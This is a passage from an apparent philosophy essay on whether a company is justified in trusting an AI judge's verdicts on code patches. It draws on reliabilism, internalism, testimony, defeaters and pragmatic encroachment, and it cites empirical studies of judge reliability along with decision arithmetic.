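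In a later reply, from the 1990s, Goldman tries to explain the intuition away. He argues that people judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with familiar good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance matches none of the good ones, so they call Norman unjustified even when told that he is reliable. Nagel objects that matching nothing familiar should leave people with no opinion rather than a negative one. The 2016 paper *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* also rejects several recent reliabilist replies, and proposes instead that both men have a special kind of higher-order defeater.

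Nagel's own reply is that the two cases do not describe reliable believers. Truetemp's device supplies a thought, and then he accepts it. Accepting puzzling thoughts without reflection is an unreliable way to form beliefs, even if every thought that arrives is true. In Case A, the judge likewise produces a verdict and the company then accepts it, as it would have accepted verdicts from any available judge. If this diagnosis is right, Case A is not a counterexample to reliabilism, because the company's beliefs do not come from a reliable process.

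A variation on Case A separates the two views more clearly. Suppose the firm selling the judge carefully tests all its models and withholds the bad ones, without the company knowing. The company could not easily have ended up with a bad judge, so its trust now has a reliable origin, but it has no more reason for that trust than before. Reliabilists, unlike internalists, can call its beliefs justified. I suspect that intuitions about this company are weaker than those about Norman. In any case, Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour's case against externalism relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility.

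### The new evil demon

BonJour used Norman to argue that reliability is not enough for justification. The new evil demon problem, which Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised in 1983, is an argument that it is not necessary either. The problem involves someone whose experiences are exactly like yours but come from a demon that wants to deceive her. Her beliefs about the world around her are false and her ways of forming them are unreliable, yet she seems just as justified as you are. *Internalism and externalism in epistemology* (Vahid, 2017) describes this intuition as widely shared.

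Many people would call the developer in Case C justified for the same reason. Her judge did well on easy patches and does badly on the hard ones she now gives it. Suppose she had drawn her test patches at random from the company's work, and the work then became harder in a way nobody could have noticed. She would have the same evidence and experiences as the developer in Case B. Michael Huemer holds that if two cases seem the same to a person in every relevant respect, she cannot be rationally required to believe something in one and withhold judgment in the other. On this principle, the two developers are equally justified, even though one judge is right 95% of the time and the other 60%.

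The intuition does not similarly support a manager who looks only at the score. The manager could have found the problem by asking one question, whereas the demon's victim has overlooked nothing.

Reliabilists have answered the demon problem in several ways. In 1986 Goldman suggested counting a process as reliable if it would be reliable in normal circumstances, meaning those that fit our general beliefs about the world. The demon victim's beliefs may then count as justified. But if easy patches are the normal ones, beliefs about hard patches also seem to count as justified, even when the judge is wrong about 40% of them.

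Other externalists say that the victim has an excuse rather than a justification: she deserves no blame, but something is still wrong with her beliefs. Cohen replied that "reasonable" and "rational" are virtual synonyms for "justified", and that reasonableness is what epistemologists have cared about. Both sides can agree that the developer in Case C was careful and that her method was bad. They disagree only about which of these facts the word "justified" should be used for, and someone deciding what to do about the patches needs to know both facts.

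### Whether a good record is reason enough

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that having been right before is not enough by itself to justify thinking a deep learning model reliable. AI judges use this kind of model, so the argument applies to the obvious reason for thinking a judge reliable, which is its past record.

The record of deep learning in general is little help, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a reliable model have failed, and those failures would not count against a particular model that succeeded. A model's score on data it has not seen is better evidence, but Duede finds two gaps in it. First, training can produce many models that score equally well but behave very differently in use, a problem known as underspecification. Second, in many fields unusual cases are common taken together, so a test may include plenty of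 them and still miss most kinds. Scientists could examine whether a more transparent model represents its subject properly, but deep learning models are too opaque for this.

Duede contrasts deep learning models with scientific instruments. People used litmus to detect acids centuries before modern chemistry, and Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of lenses. They could rely on these instruments because a physical process connected the instrument to the world. Once they had established the conditions under which an instrument worked, they could count on it to keep working in those conditions, as mercury always expands at the same rate when heated. Computer simulations have no physical connection to what they simulate, but scientists know which mathematical principles a simulation applies and when those principles hold. Duede argues that a deep learning model offers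 neither kind of assurance.

He also doesn't think such a model is like a human expert. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and others reviewed the proof. But the mathematician's reputation is a good reason to accept the theorem only because there is a proof that someone can evaluate. Even if there are reasons for a model's outputs, nobody can inspect them as a reviewer can inspect a proof.

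Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, but that the justification must be of a new kind, perhaps drawing on experiments that probe how models behave. His argument concerns belief in a model's reliability, so a reliabilist could accept all of it and still hold that a reliable model's outputs justify belief.

His case against track records is stronger for Case C than for Case B. Suppose a company could establish the right answers for 500 patches drawn at random from its current work, and found the judge right on 95% of them. The judge's accuracy on that work would very probably lie between 93% and 97%, whether or not anyone understood the model. Unusual patches do not upset this estimate, because each verdict is simply right or wrong and no patch can add more than one error to the count. They matter when a single error could be disastrous. And if the work changes,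 as it does in Case C, the estimate no longer applies. (Planted faults, which the company in Case B used, are weaker evidence than a random sample, since they may be easier to spot than the faults that coding agents produce themselves.)

### Bergmann's dilemma

Michael Bergmann used the internalists' case of Norman against them. Internalists say that a believer must be aware, or able to become aware, of something that contributes to her justification. In *A Dilemma for Internalism*, Bergmann calls this awareness strong if she is aware of the thing as contributing to her justification, and weak otherwise.

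Weak awareness does not help Norman. Suppose he feels a slight tingle whenever his power is at work but does not connect it with his beliefs being right. From his point of view, his belief about the President is still no better than a hunch. A developer would be in the same position if the figure 0.95 appeared beside every verdict and she did not know what it measured.

Requiring strong awareness may lead to an infinite regress. The developer must take 0.95 as a sign that the judge is usually right, and be justified in doing so. For that, she must be aware of something else that supports her interpretation, and be justified in taking it as support, and so on. As Fumerton explains in his review of Bergmann's *Justification Without Awareness*, she would need infinitely many justified beliefs of ever greater complexity. Requiring only that she be able to form these beliefs doesn't solve the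 problem, because nobody has that ability.

Internalists have challenged both halves of the argument. *Bergmann's dilemma* argues that some versions of weak awareness leave the believer better off than Norman, and that some versions of strong awareness avoid the regress. *Responding to a Dilemma for Internalism* (2007) proposes that a person can be strongly aware of something without having a further belief about it. There would then be no further belief to justify, and the regress would not start.

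Fumerton's answer relies on direct acquaintance. Someone with a headache who thinks "I am in pain" is directly aware of the pain and of the match between the pain and the thought. He argues that a person who is directly aware of everything relevant to the truth of her thought feels no need for further assurance. This is plausible for headaches, but a developer who was directly aware that a patch worked would not need a judge. Fumerton also offers a test for whether a condition justifies a belief. Suppose a person meets the condition but has no way of discovering that she does. If meeting it leaves her no more assured that her belief is true, the condition is not what justifies her. In Case A, the judge's unknown accuracy fails this test.

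A more modest answer applies the requirement only to sources such as AI judges. The developer then needs evidence about her judge, but she can read the test report without first having evidence about her eyesight. This avoids Bergmann's regress, although it leaves open whether she can test the judge without relying on another one. It also needs some explanation of why judges require evidence and eyes do not. Some internalists already use a sliding scale on which children can be justified more easily than adults, because nobody expects children to scrutinise their reasons. That may explain why companies have to meet a higher standard than children, but not why the standard should differ between two sources used by the same person.

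### Is reading a verdict like seeing or like inferring?

Fumerton's best-known principle supplies the missing explanation. To be justified in believing p by inferring it from E, a person must be justified in believing both E and that E makes p probable. His example is a palm reader who predicts that Fred will die soon because the "lifeline" on his palm is short. A palm reader who has no idea what palm lines have to do with length of life is not justified in the prediction. This seems right even if, unknown to everyone, some disease does shorten both lifelines and lives.

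In Case A, E is "the judge accepted this patch" and p is "this patch works". The developer can see that E is true, but she has no justification for thinking that it makes p probable. If she knows that five out of six of the agents' patches are good, she can still be about 83% confident in a patch before the judge reviews it. Accepted patches are good 99% of the time, but under Fumerton's principle she cannot raise her confidence to that level, because she has no grounds for thinking that the judge can tell good patches from bad ones.

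The principle applies only to inference. A toddler who sees a dog does not infer that it is there, so she needs no view about whether her eyesight is reliable. If reading a verdict were like seeing, the principle would not apply to the developer either.

The comparison has some merit. An engineer who has used a judge every day for a year may see a green tick and think that the patch is fine, without conscious reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. But in Armstrong's comparison the thermometer reading corresponds to the believer's own belief, whereas the engineer is looking at a reading on someone else's device.

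Lyons's account of perception gives a more exact test. He argues that a belief can be justified without inference only if it comes from what he calls a primal system. Such a system must work without any reasoning that the person can observe in herself, and it must have developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Lyons uses the second condition to explain why Norman's belief is unjustified, since his power seems to have arrived suddenly, as if from a surgical prank. The engineer's reaction to the tick may meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what she has learned. People learning to sort male from female chicks by sight can find out which birds they got wrong. If nobody can check the patches, the engineer never finds out which ticks were wrong, and she would have developed the same habit with a bad judge.

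When the patches can't be checked, reading a verdict is much more like inferring, and Fumerton's principle applies. An engineer who had spent years learning which accepted patches failed might come to read verdicts the way a radiologist reads scans, but by then she would also have plenty of evidence about the judge's reliability.

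## The view that a judge may be trusted until there is reason for doubt

Fumerton's principle is demanding if we apply it to everything people learn from others. Few people who ask a stranger the time could show that strangers are usually right about it. Some philosophers therefore hold that a person may rely on certain sources without first having evidence in their favour, until she has a reason not to. If an AI judge is such a source, the company in Case A, whose accurate judge nobody has tested, is justified in believing the judge's verdicts as long as it knows of no reason to doubt them.

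### Default trust in perception and in presuppositions

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, defends default trust in perception. He grants the sceptic that perception never gives certainty and that new information could always undermine beliefs based on it. But he holds that when there seems to be a hand in front of you, you are justified in believing that there is, and this justification does not rest on any other, including any justification for thinking that your eyes work. This position is known as dogmatism. Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, asks why the mere feel of an experience should suggest that a belief is true. He argues that experiences justify beliefs partly because we have justified background beliefs that such experiences tend to indicate the truth.

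Even if Pryor is right, dogmatism justifies only the engineer's belief that her screen says "accept". It does not justify a belief that the patch works, because the patch itself does not give her that impression.

Crispin Wright's version concerns the presuppositions of whole areas of thought, such as the existence of a material world. He calls these presuppositions cornerstones because, without warrant for them, nobody could rationally claim warrant for the beliefs that depend on them. In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), Wright argues that people are entitled to accept cornerstones without evidence and without doing anything to earn that entitlement. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (2007) contrasts this view with Pryor's dogmatism. Pryor denies that perception needs a warranted presupposition, whereas Wright thinks that it does and that entitlement provides the warrant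 without evidence.

*Epistemic Entitlement and the Leaching Problem* (2016) examines one objection, that knowledge could hardly rest on something less secure than itself. Moretti and Wright (2022) explain in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching* that Wright answers by admitting that accepting a cornerstone is risky but denying that the risk takes away our entitlement to ordinary claims to knowledge.

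Wright's argument does not justify skipping an available test of a judge. "This judge is reliable" resembles a cornerstone for beliefs based on the judge's verdicts, but Wright's cornerstones are beyond all possible evidence, and a company can get evidence about a judge by planting faults in a few hundred patches. People can also think about software without trusting the judge. Without the judge, the company in Case A would still have its engineers and know that five in six of its patches are good. Wright's argument might apply if the only way to test a judge were to trust another judge.

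### Taking someone's word

The version of this view closest to the case of AI judges concerns testimony. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, imagines a stranger who tells you that she grew up in Spokane, and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. You have no particular evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Philosophers who follow Thomas Reid think you may believe her, while those who follow David Hume say you need independent reasons to think she is sincere and competent.

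Reid's side can point out that children have to believe people before they can check anything, and that adults check only a tiny part of what they hear. Hume's side can answer that adults still have a great deal of evidence about who tends to be right about what. The stranger's claim about where she grew up is an easy case for both sides, because nearly everyone knows where they grew up. But someone who believed the same stranger's diagnosis of a rash would seem gullible. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) similarly argues that the account given by Tyler Burge, the best-known recent defender of Reid's side, cannot adequately separate legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones.

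In 1993 Burge defended his Acceptance Principle, that a person is entitled to accept something a source presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason not to. By "entitlement" he means a right to hold a belief even if one cannot give reasons for it. *Cognition through Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that the believer need not even have the concept of a reason.

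Graham reconstructs Burge's argument in two steps. Intelligible assertions come from rational beings, so an intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source. Rational beings have perception, memory and powers of reasoning that mostly lead them to true beliefs, so a rational source is a sign that the assertion is true, though both signs can mislead. One difficulty is that lying is often rational. Burge replied that one of reason's functions is to present the truth regardless of personal interests, and that someone who lies for gain is to that extent less than fully rational. On this view, a hearer may presume that the speaker is not lying for gain unless she has evidence of some special motive.

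Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, most of the alarms raised by a rabbit's danger detector may be false. Much of what people say also depends on perception, and Graham doubts that reflection alone can establish that perception is reliable. If testimony is reliable because of contingent facts about human social life, it may not be reliable when it comes from sources that have no such life.

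### Does an AI judge qualify?

Burge's argument is meant to cover any rational source, and Graham remarks that it would apply equally to a Martian or an intelligent blob. An AI judge that explains its verdicts in clear English produces intelligible assertions. But intelligibility was a good sign of rationality when only beings with beliefs and purposes of their own could write a page of sensible comments on a program. A language model learns to write such comments from human examples, so its fluency doesn't settle whether it is also rational in Burge's sense.

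Burge extended default trust to some computers. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a program to check 1,834 maps in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Burge argued in 1998 that mathematicians were entitled to accept the output. Appel and Haken understood each kind of step the program took and could have carried out the steps themselves, given enough time. Nobody can follow an AI judge's review of a patch in this way, so the example does not show that default trust extends to AI judges.

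Burge's account also raises a problem about what he calls normal conditions, roughly the conditions in which people acquired the ability in question. He requires a source to be reliable only in these conditions, and a hearer keeps her entitlement if she leaves them without any sign that she has. People learned to understand assertions by talking to other people. On Burge's account, an engineer who reads a review under a colleague's name, not knowing that he pasted it from a model, may well be entitled to believe it. The engineers in Case A know that they are reading a model's output, so they have a reason to ask whether the usual presumption applies.

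People ordinarily trust one another partly because they share interests. A stranger rarely gains by giving false directions, and colleagues usually want their project to succeed. A model has no comparable stake in the company's product. Its provider wants to keep customers, but that motivates the provider to correct only the errors customers notice. If nobody can check the patches, the provider loses no business over the faults its judge missed.

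Accountability has the same weakness. An engineer who approves bad patches may lose her colleagues' respect or her job, so she has a reason to be careful and to admit when she is unsure. Nobody can shame a model, and though the company can replace it and perhaps sue the provider, it can do so only after someone discovers the errors.

The argument from a common way of life applies better to models, because they learn from human writing and use most words much as people do. But living among people also teaches us what they tend to get right and how to notice their mistakes. For example, a colleague who is confused will often hesitate. Developers have had only a few years to learn such things about models, and what they learn about one model may not hold for its successor.

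These comparisons give little reason to trust an AI judge the way we trust a stranger about her home town. A defender of the view might still say that trust is the right starting point for any source, but must then say how easily a developer can lose the justification for that trust.

### Defeaters, and two studies that supply them

Following John Pollock, philosophers distinguish two main kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false. If an accepted patch crashes the product, the engineer has a rebutting defeater for her belief that it works. An undercutting defeater weakens the support that the grounds give the belief, but leaves open whether the belief is false. If she learns that the judge received only half of the patch, its "accept" is no longer much reason to believe that the patch works, though it may still work.

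Research on AI judges mostly supplies undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that a verdict is good evidence rather than reasons to think it is false. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 exchanges between people and AI systems, along with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each judge assessed every exchange against the full list and against each rule separately, five times each way. In one exchange, an AI system told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised them to "try it for a few weeks". Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given the whole list.

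This was typical. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant difference, and the judge almost always found fewer violations of a rule when it was presented with others. Many of the largest differences involved style rules, such as being concise, but all six judges were also more lenient about a rule against pursuing objectives other than those the system was given.

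Liao and colleagues also measured how often a judge's verdict on a whole list of rules differed from what its verdicts on each rule separately implied, assuming that breaking any one rule means failing the whole list. The rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched those verdicts. The judges were therefore combining their verdicts correctly but applying the rules differently in the longer list.

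The study has no ground truth, so the lenient verdicts may be right. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a violation in 2% of separate checks, and its errors are independent. With 57 rules, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 68% of harmless exchanges (1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 0.68). But two conflicting verdicts on the same question can't both be right. If the two methods disagree in 40% of exchanges, their average accuracy is at most 80%, and if they disagree in 80%, it is at most 60%. These limits hold unless the surrounding rules properly change what each rule means, as they sometimes do in law. In that case, the two methods would test different things, and a company would need to know which one it meant to test.

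*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with clinicians in scoring about 3,000 answers to 524 questions from Rwandan community health workers. Five models and local clinicians had written the answers. Six other Rwandan clinicians, working in two groups, scored them from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria and discussed any large disagreements. Five AI judges then scored the same answers. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

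The best judge, Claude-4.1-Opus, was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, a model specialised in medicine, managed three and GPT-OSS none. Gemini-2.5-Pro was too lenient on eight criteria, while GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. (All five judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better.)

Even equivalence is a modest achievement here, since a judge can match the clinicians' average score and still disagree with them about which answers are good. Agreement between an AI judge and a clinician averaged 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two clinicians averaged only 0.32, and the clinicians rated answers written by clinicians more favourably than answers written by models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might disagree with the clinicians because it is closer to the truth.

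That defence doesn't work for demographic bias. The clinicians found some bias in the answers, but almost every AI judge gave every answer a perfect score. A score that never varies cannot help anyone tell a biased answer from an unbiased one, whoever was right about particular answers.

### From tested judges to an untested one

The company in Case A uses none of these judges, and it reviews patches rather than medical advice. Whether the studies give it a reason for doubt depends on how far their findings generalise.

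Williams and colleagues note that one model's success or failure as a judge does not establish whether the whole class is reliable. Judges differ too much for that. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had thirteen judges mark answers to trivia questions, with the correct answers supplied. They scored each judge's agreement with people on a scale that corrects for chance, with 100 as perfect agreement. The three best judges scored in the high 80s, while Llama-3 8B scored 59. In the Rwandan study, Gemini's leniency would have been a poor guide to how GPT-5 judged.

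A defect found in every judge tested is much better evidence about the next one. If a developer began with no idea how common the multi-rule inconsistency was and treated the six judges as a random sample, Laplace's rule of succession would give a probability of 7/8 that a new judge has it too. The judges were not a random sample, so the figure is only illustrative, but she should expect the problem in her own judge if she gives it a coding standard with dozens of rules. The finding is much weaker evidence about a judge that is asked only whether a patch works.

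Defects found in some judges may not appear in others, even within the same field. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that AI judges agreed strongly with human raters on summaries of medical records, with a correlation of 0.818 for the best model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey, finds moderate to strong agreement with experts overall but still calls for careful validation. OpenAI's HealthBench study found that GPT-4.1 matched clinicians on all 34 criteria the study examined. As Williams and colleagues explain, HealthBench gave its judge specific requirements for each case and asked only whether an answer met them, whereas their own judges had to score general qualities.

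A particular defect is strong evidence only about similar judges doing similar tasks, because accuracy varies so much with the model, the task and the wording of the question. But that variation is itself a reason for doubt. Suppose someone takes a thermometer from a box in which she knows many are broken. Nothing suggests that this one is broken, yet she should check it before relying on it. A developer who knows how much judges vary is in a similar position whenever she uses one in a new way. She can still trust strangers about their home towns, because she knows that people rarely get those wrong.

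### When evidence answers a defeater

The defender can reply that the judge may be trusted again if evidence removes the reason for doubt, and that removing one doubt can take far less evidence than showing that a judge is reliable in general. For example, a company worried about how its judge handles long lists of rules can have it review some patches with and without a long list and compare the verdicts, without knowing which patches are good.

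The company can also try to repair the judge. Liao and colleagues trained one model, Gemma-4-31B, to bring its verdicts on the full list of rules into line with its verdicts on each rule separately. On exchanges outside the training set, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Requiring a verdict on each rule first was less dependable, reducing inconsistency in three judges but increasing it in two, so a company has to measure the effect on its own judge. Success would also address only the objection that the judge contradicts itself. The judge could become perfectly consistent and still be wrong, because the researchers chose the separate verdicts as the standard and say that training in the opposite direction would have been equally valid.

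This reply works well against specific doubts. It is harder to answer the broader doubt that judges vary too much for anyone to trust a new one on a new task. To do so, the company would need evidence that this judge does well on this kind of question, which is what the internalist already asked for. Default trust, like reliabilism, then differs from internalism mainly over a developer who has heard nothing about the faults of AI judges. Under default trust, she may rely on the judge more readily than a colleague who has read the research, which is awkward unless the defender adds that a company ought to find out what is commonly known about its tools.

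In Case C, the developer begins to doubt the judge when she notices that the patches have become harder. Only evidence about the judge's reliability on hard patches can resolve that doubt, and she may have no direct way to get it if nobody can establish which hard patches work.

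## The view that acting on a verdict demands more than believing it

A company with a backlog of hard patches must decide what to do with them, even if nobody can establish which ones work. Some philosophers therefore separate believing that a patch works from deciding to use it. On this view, the judge's actual reliability may be enough to justify the belief, but to use the patch responsibly the developer also needs reasons she could give if asked. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* similarly argues that a physician should have good grounds for thinking a medical AI trustworthy before she acts on its predictions. In Case A, where the judge is accurate but untested, the company could be justified in believing that a patch works and still be irresponsible to install it in an infusion pump.

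Schmidt and Blatt defend a detailed version of this position. They keep the reliabilist idea that someone can learn from a reliable system even if nobody knows that it is reliable. But they argue that people deciding whether to trust a system cannot see its reliability from the outside, so a theory meant to guide them must also require explicit reasons to think the system reliable. They find this requirement already in computational reliabilism, whose founders appealed to the JJ principle.

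### The person and the machine together

Schmidt and Blatt's main example is KIARA, a project to build a rescue robot for emergencies such as dirty bombs. The robot maps radiation as it explores a building, and a police officer uses the map to judge where the danger is. The map is currently designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so it may miss some of the contamination in a laboratory. It may also miss alpha or beta rays where there are gamma rays. An officer who knows this will be wary of an area that looks clear, while an untrained one may walk straight in.

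Schmidt and Blatt conclude that justified belief depends on the reliability of the human and the computer together. That reliability depends heavily on how often the computer is right, but also on what the person concludes from its outputs. In code review, for example, a judge can be much better at finding security bugs than performance bugs. An engineer who reads "accept" as "probably no security hole" may then form her beliefs reliably, while a colleague who reads it as "nothing wrong here" does not. A company that measures only the judge's error rates therefore misses how engineers interpret its verdicts.

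People learn from repeated use when to rely on a system, and an update can make what they have learned obsolete. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites research in which people and a system together performed much worse after an update, then recovered as the users adjusted. An update that makes a judge more accurate could therefore still make a company's decisions worse for a while.

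### Certifiers

Most people who depend on a system can't assess it themselves. The KIARA robot's software, for example, may come from hundreds of developers, and its users can't tell how carefully each of them worked. Schmidt and Blatt argue that users and the public must usually rely on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and whose work is scrutinised by experts. To assess a system, a certifier needs what they call a construction model, a document that lists the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. The certifier should also check that users are properly trained. Schmidt and Blatt think that people in liberal democracies are usually justified in trusting certifiers, because free speech allows critics to expose misconduct.

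Certification works well for the radiation map because a certifier can put a source of known strength in a room and check whether the map shows it. But if nobody can tell which patches work, a certificate for a judge of those patches would rest on the same indirect evidence that the company could gather itself. A certifier could still help. In Case C, any competent certifier would have asked whether the judge's score came from patches as hard as the current ones.

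### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

An engineer who has good reason to trust a judge must still decide what to do with her own opinion of a patch. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers the proposal that she should discard it. Linda Zagzebski has defended this view, called preemptionism, for human experts. The argument is that if a doctor's diagnoses are right more often than yours, mixing your own opinion into hers can only make you less accurate.

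Lange thinks that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict is worse advice for AI systems than for doctors. A system's record of success may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. The system also gives them few signs of trouble, since it does not hesitate as a doubtful expert might. And users who replace their own reasons with an unexplained output are left with no reasons of their own. Lange proposes instead that users should treat the output as one reason among their others.

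An example shows what each view gets right. Suppose that a judge is right 95% of the time and an engineer 70%, that each is as likely to err on a good patch as on a bad one, that their errors are independent, and that half the patches are good. If the judge accepts a patch that the engineer would have rejected, the patch has an 89% chance of being good. If she would have accepted it too, the chance is 98%. She should side with the judge in both cases, as the preemptionist says. But if she discards her own opinion, she will be 95% confident in both, and the difference between 89% and 98% may determine whether she should use the patch.

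Lange turns his view into a rule. A user should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which anyone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise she should defer. The hard patches in Case C fall under the first condition, and in Case A the judge has no validated area. However, the instruction to defer in all other cases fits Lange's own view badly. The engineer in the example is much less reliable than the judge and may have no information to add, so none of the four conditions applies, yet her disagreement should still lower her confidence to 89%.

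The example also assumes that she knows both accuracy figures. Hatherley points out that it is often unclear whether a system or its user is more reliable, partly because one may be more reliable across the whole population and the other in a particular group of cases. Lange accepts that few current systems would qualify for the deference he describes.

### Moral justification

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people who deploy machine learning are already reliabilists in practice, since they accept a model's outputs without knowing why they are right. The paper accepts reliabilism as an account of justified belief but argues that it is not enough to justify using a model to make decisions that can change someone's life.

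The paper's main example is COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending to help officials decide whether to release them. A prisoner cannot tell the program about extenuating circumstances, and a statistic about 10,000 prisoners does not explain why he in particular is likely to be arrested again. According to the paper, a decision is morally justified only if people can contest it and someone is accountable for it. A model does not meet these conditions, so the organisation using it has to build human processes around it that do.

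Appeals correct errors, so a reliabilist could reply that a program with a good appeals process is part of a more reliable system. But a prisoner is owed a hearing even if hearings rarely change the result. The right to contest a decision matters less for patches than for prisoners, because a hospital patient is not the subject of the judge's verdict, and an engineer can at least give a language model new information and ask it to review a patch again. Accountability matters just as much in both cases. A patient whose infusion pump failed could fairly ask who decided to trust the judge, and why. The company in Case A could not answer that the judge was reliable, because it did not know whether the judge was reliable.

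Accountability does not tell the company how accurate a judge has to be, though. A manager can take full responsibility for a reckless release.

### Whether high stakes take away knowledge

Schmidt and Blatt argue that a process must be more accurate to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. It must at least produce more true beliefs than false ones, and the radiation map needs a far higher proportion of true beliefs than that. They base this on pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether someone knows something can depend partly on what is at stake for her.

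The standard examples are the bank cases, which Keith DeRose introduced in 1992. In one version, Hannah plans to deposit a cheque on a Friday afternoon but finds long queues at the bank. She remembers that the bank was open on an earlier Saturday and decides to come back the next day. If little depends on the cheque, it seems natural to say that she knows the bank will be open. If missing the deposit would be disastrous, it seems that she doesn't know this and should go and check, because banks sometimes change their hours. In both cases she has the same evidence, and the bank is in fact open on Saturday.

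Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, sets out an argument that relies less on how people use the word "know". Jeremy, who is in no hurry, asks a man at a station whether a train stops at Foxboro, and the man says that it does. Matt overhears. He urgently needs to get to Foxboro, so he ought to check before boarding. The argument has three steps:

1. If someone knows something, she may act as if it is true.
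2. Jeremy may act as if the train stops at Foxboro, but Matt may not, although they have the same evidence.
3. Jeremy knows that the train stops there.

The first two steps imply that Matt doesn't know it. The only relevant difference between him and Jeremy is how much each has to lose, so the stakes can affect what a person knows.

Purists, who hold that practical interests make no difference to knowledge, usually reject the first step. Kim reports one of their counterexamples, in which a surgeon has studied a patient's chart and knows that she must remove the left kidney, but it is still reasonable for her to check again just before she operates. Timothy Williamson suggested a reply that keeps the link between knowledge and action. On this reply, Jeremy and Matt both know that the train will stop, but neither knows that he knows, and people are less forgiving of this when more is at stake.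 McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines the related proposal that high stakes can defeat a person's reason for acting while leaving her knowledge intact.

The bank cases themselves are also open to some doubt. Roeber finds that changing only what Hannah says in the high-stakes case can make it seem that she does know, so people may be responding to her words rather than her situation. According to Kim, experiments on how ordinary people judge such cases have been inconclusive.

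The surgeon is a serious problem for encroachment, because it would be odd for her to say she doesn't know which kidney to remove. Brown (2008) argues in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* that the standard for relying on something varies with the context, and is sometimes higher than knowledge and sometimes lower. In her example of the lower standard, a woman checks a train timetable online without knowing that a hacker has replaced it with last season's. Her train happens to be in both timetables. Most philosophers would say she doesn't know when it leaves, since she is right by luck, but it seems appropriate for her to rely on the timetable.

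The dispute makes little practical difference to an engineer deciding whether to install a patch on an infusion pump. A purist can say that she knows the patch works but should not install it yet, while a defender of encroachment can say that she does not know it works. Neither answer requires her to have evidence about the judge. If high stakes only raise the accuracy needed, an untested judge that is right 99.99% of the time could meet the higher standard without anyone knowing. Schmidt and Blatt add that the reasons a person gives should be more thorough when more is at stake. That demand is separate from accuracy, and the best argument for it comes from the engineer's decision.

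### The arithmetic of relying on a judge

Suppose that using a good patch gains the company G, using a bad one loses it L, and rejecting a patch gains and loses nothing. Let p be the probability, given the developer's evidence, that a patch the judge has accepted is good. Using it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

p > L/(L + G).

If L is three times G, as it might be for a hobbyist's game, p must exceed 75%. In Case A, the company knows that five in six of its agents' patches are good, so it could responsibly use an accepted patch in the game. But it could have done the same without a judge. If L is 1,000 times G, p must exceed about 99.9%.

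Now consider a developer who has not tested her judge. She thinks it equally likely that 99.9% or 90% of the patches it accepts are good. For her, p is the average of the two, 94.95%, which is far too low when L is 1,000G. She must not rely on the judge, even if it is in fact the better one. (At exactly these stakes, even a judge known to be right 99.9% of the time would fall just short, because the precise threshold is 99.9001%.)

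When L is 500G, the threshold is 99.8%, so the better judge would be worth using if she knew she had it. The table shows what she can expect from using 1,000 accepted patches.

| What the developer knows | Expected number of bad patches | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of accepted patches are good | 1 | Gain of 499G |
| 90% of accepted patches are good | 100 | Loss of 49,100G |
| It is equally likely to be either | 50.5 | Loss of about 24,300G |

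If she has the better judge, there will rarely be more than four bad patches, and if she has the worse one, there will usually be between 80 and 120, so she will almost certainly not see about 50. Checking more patches does not average this risk away, because every verdict comes from the same judge. If each patch went to a different judge, each with an independent and even chance of being good or poor, the total would probably be close to 50. The expected loss would be the same, but a company that could survive 50 failures and not 100 would have reason to care about the difference.

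A test is valuable because it can change what she does. Without one, she should reject all 1,000 patches and gain nothing. If a test could show for certain which judge she had, she would have an even chance of gaining 499G, and would otherwise still reject the patches. The test is therefore worth up to about 250G, though she may have to check a great many patches to show that a judge meets so high a standard. If L were 1,000G, the test would be worth nothing, because she should use neither judge whatever the result.

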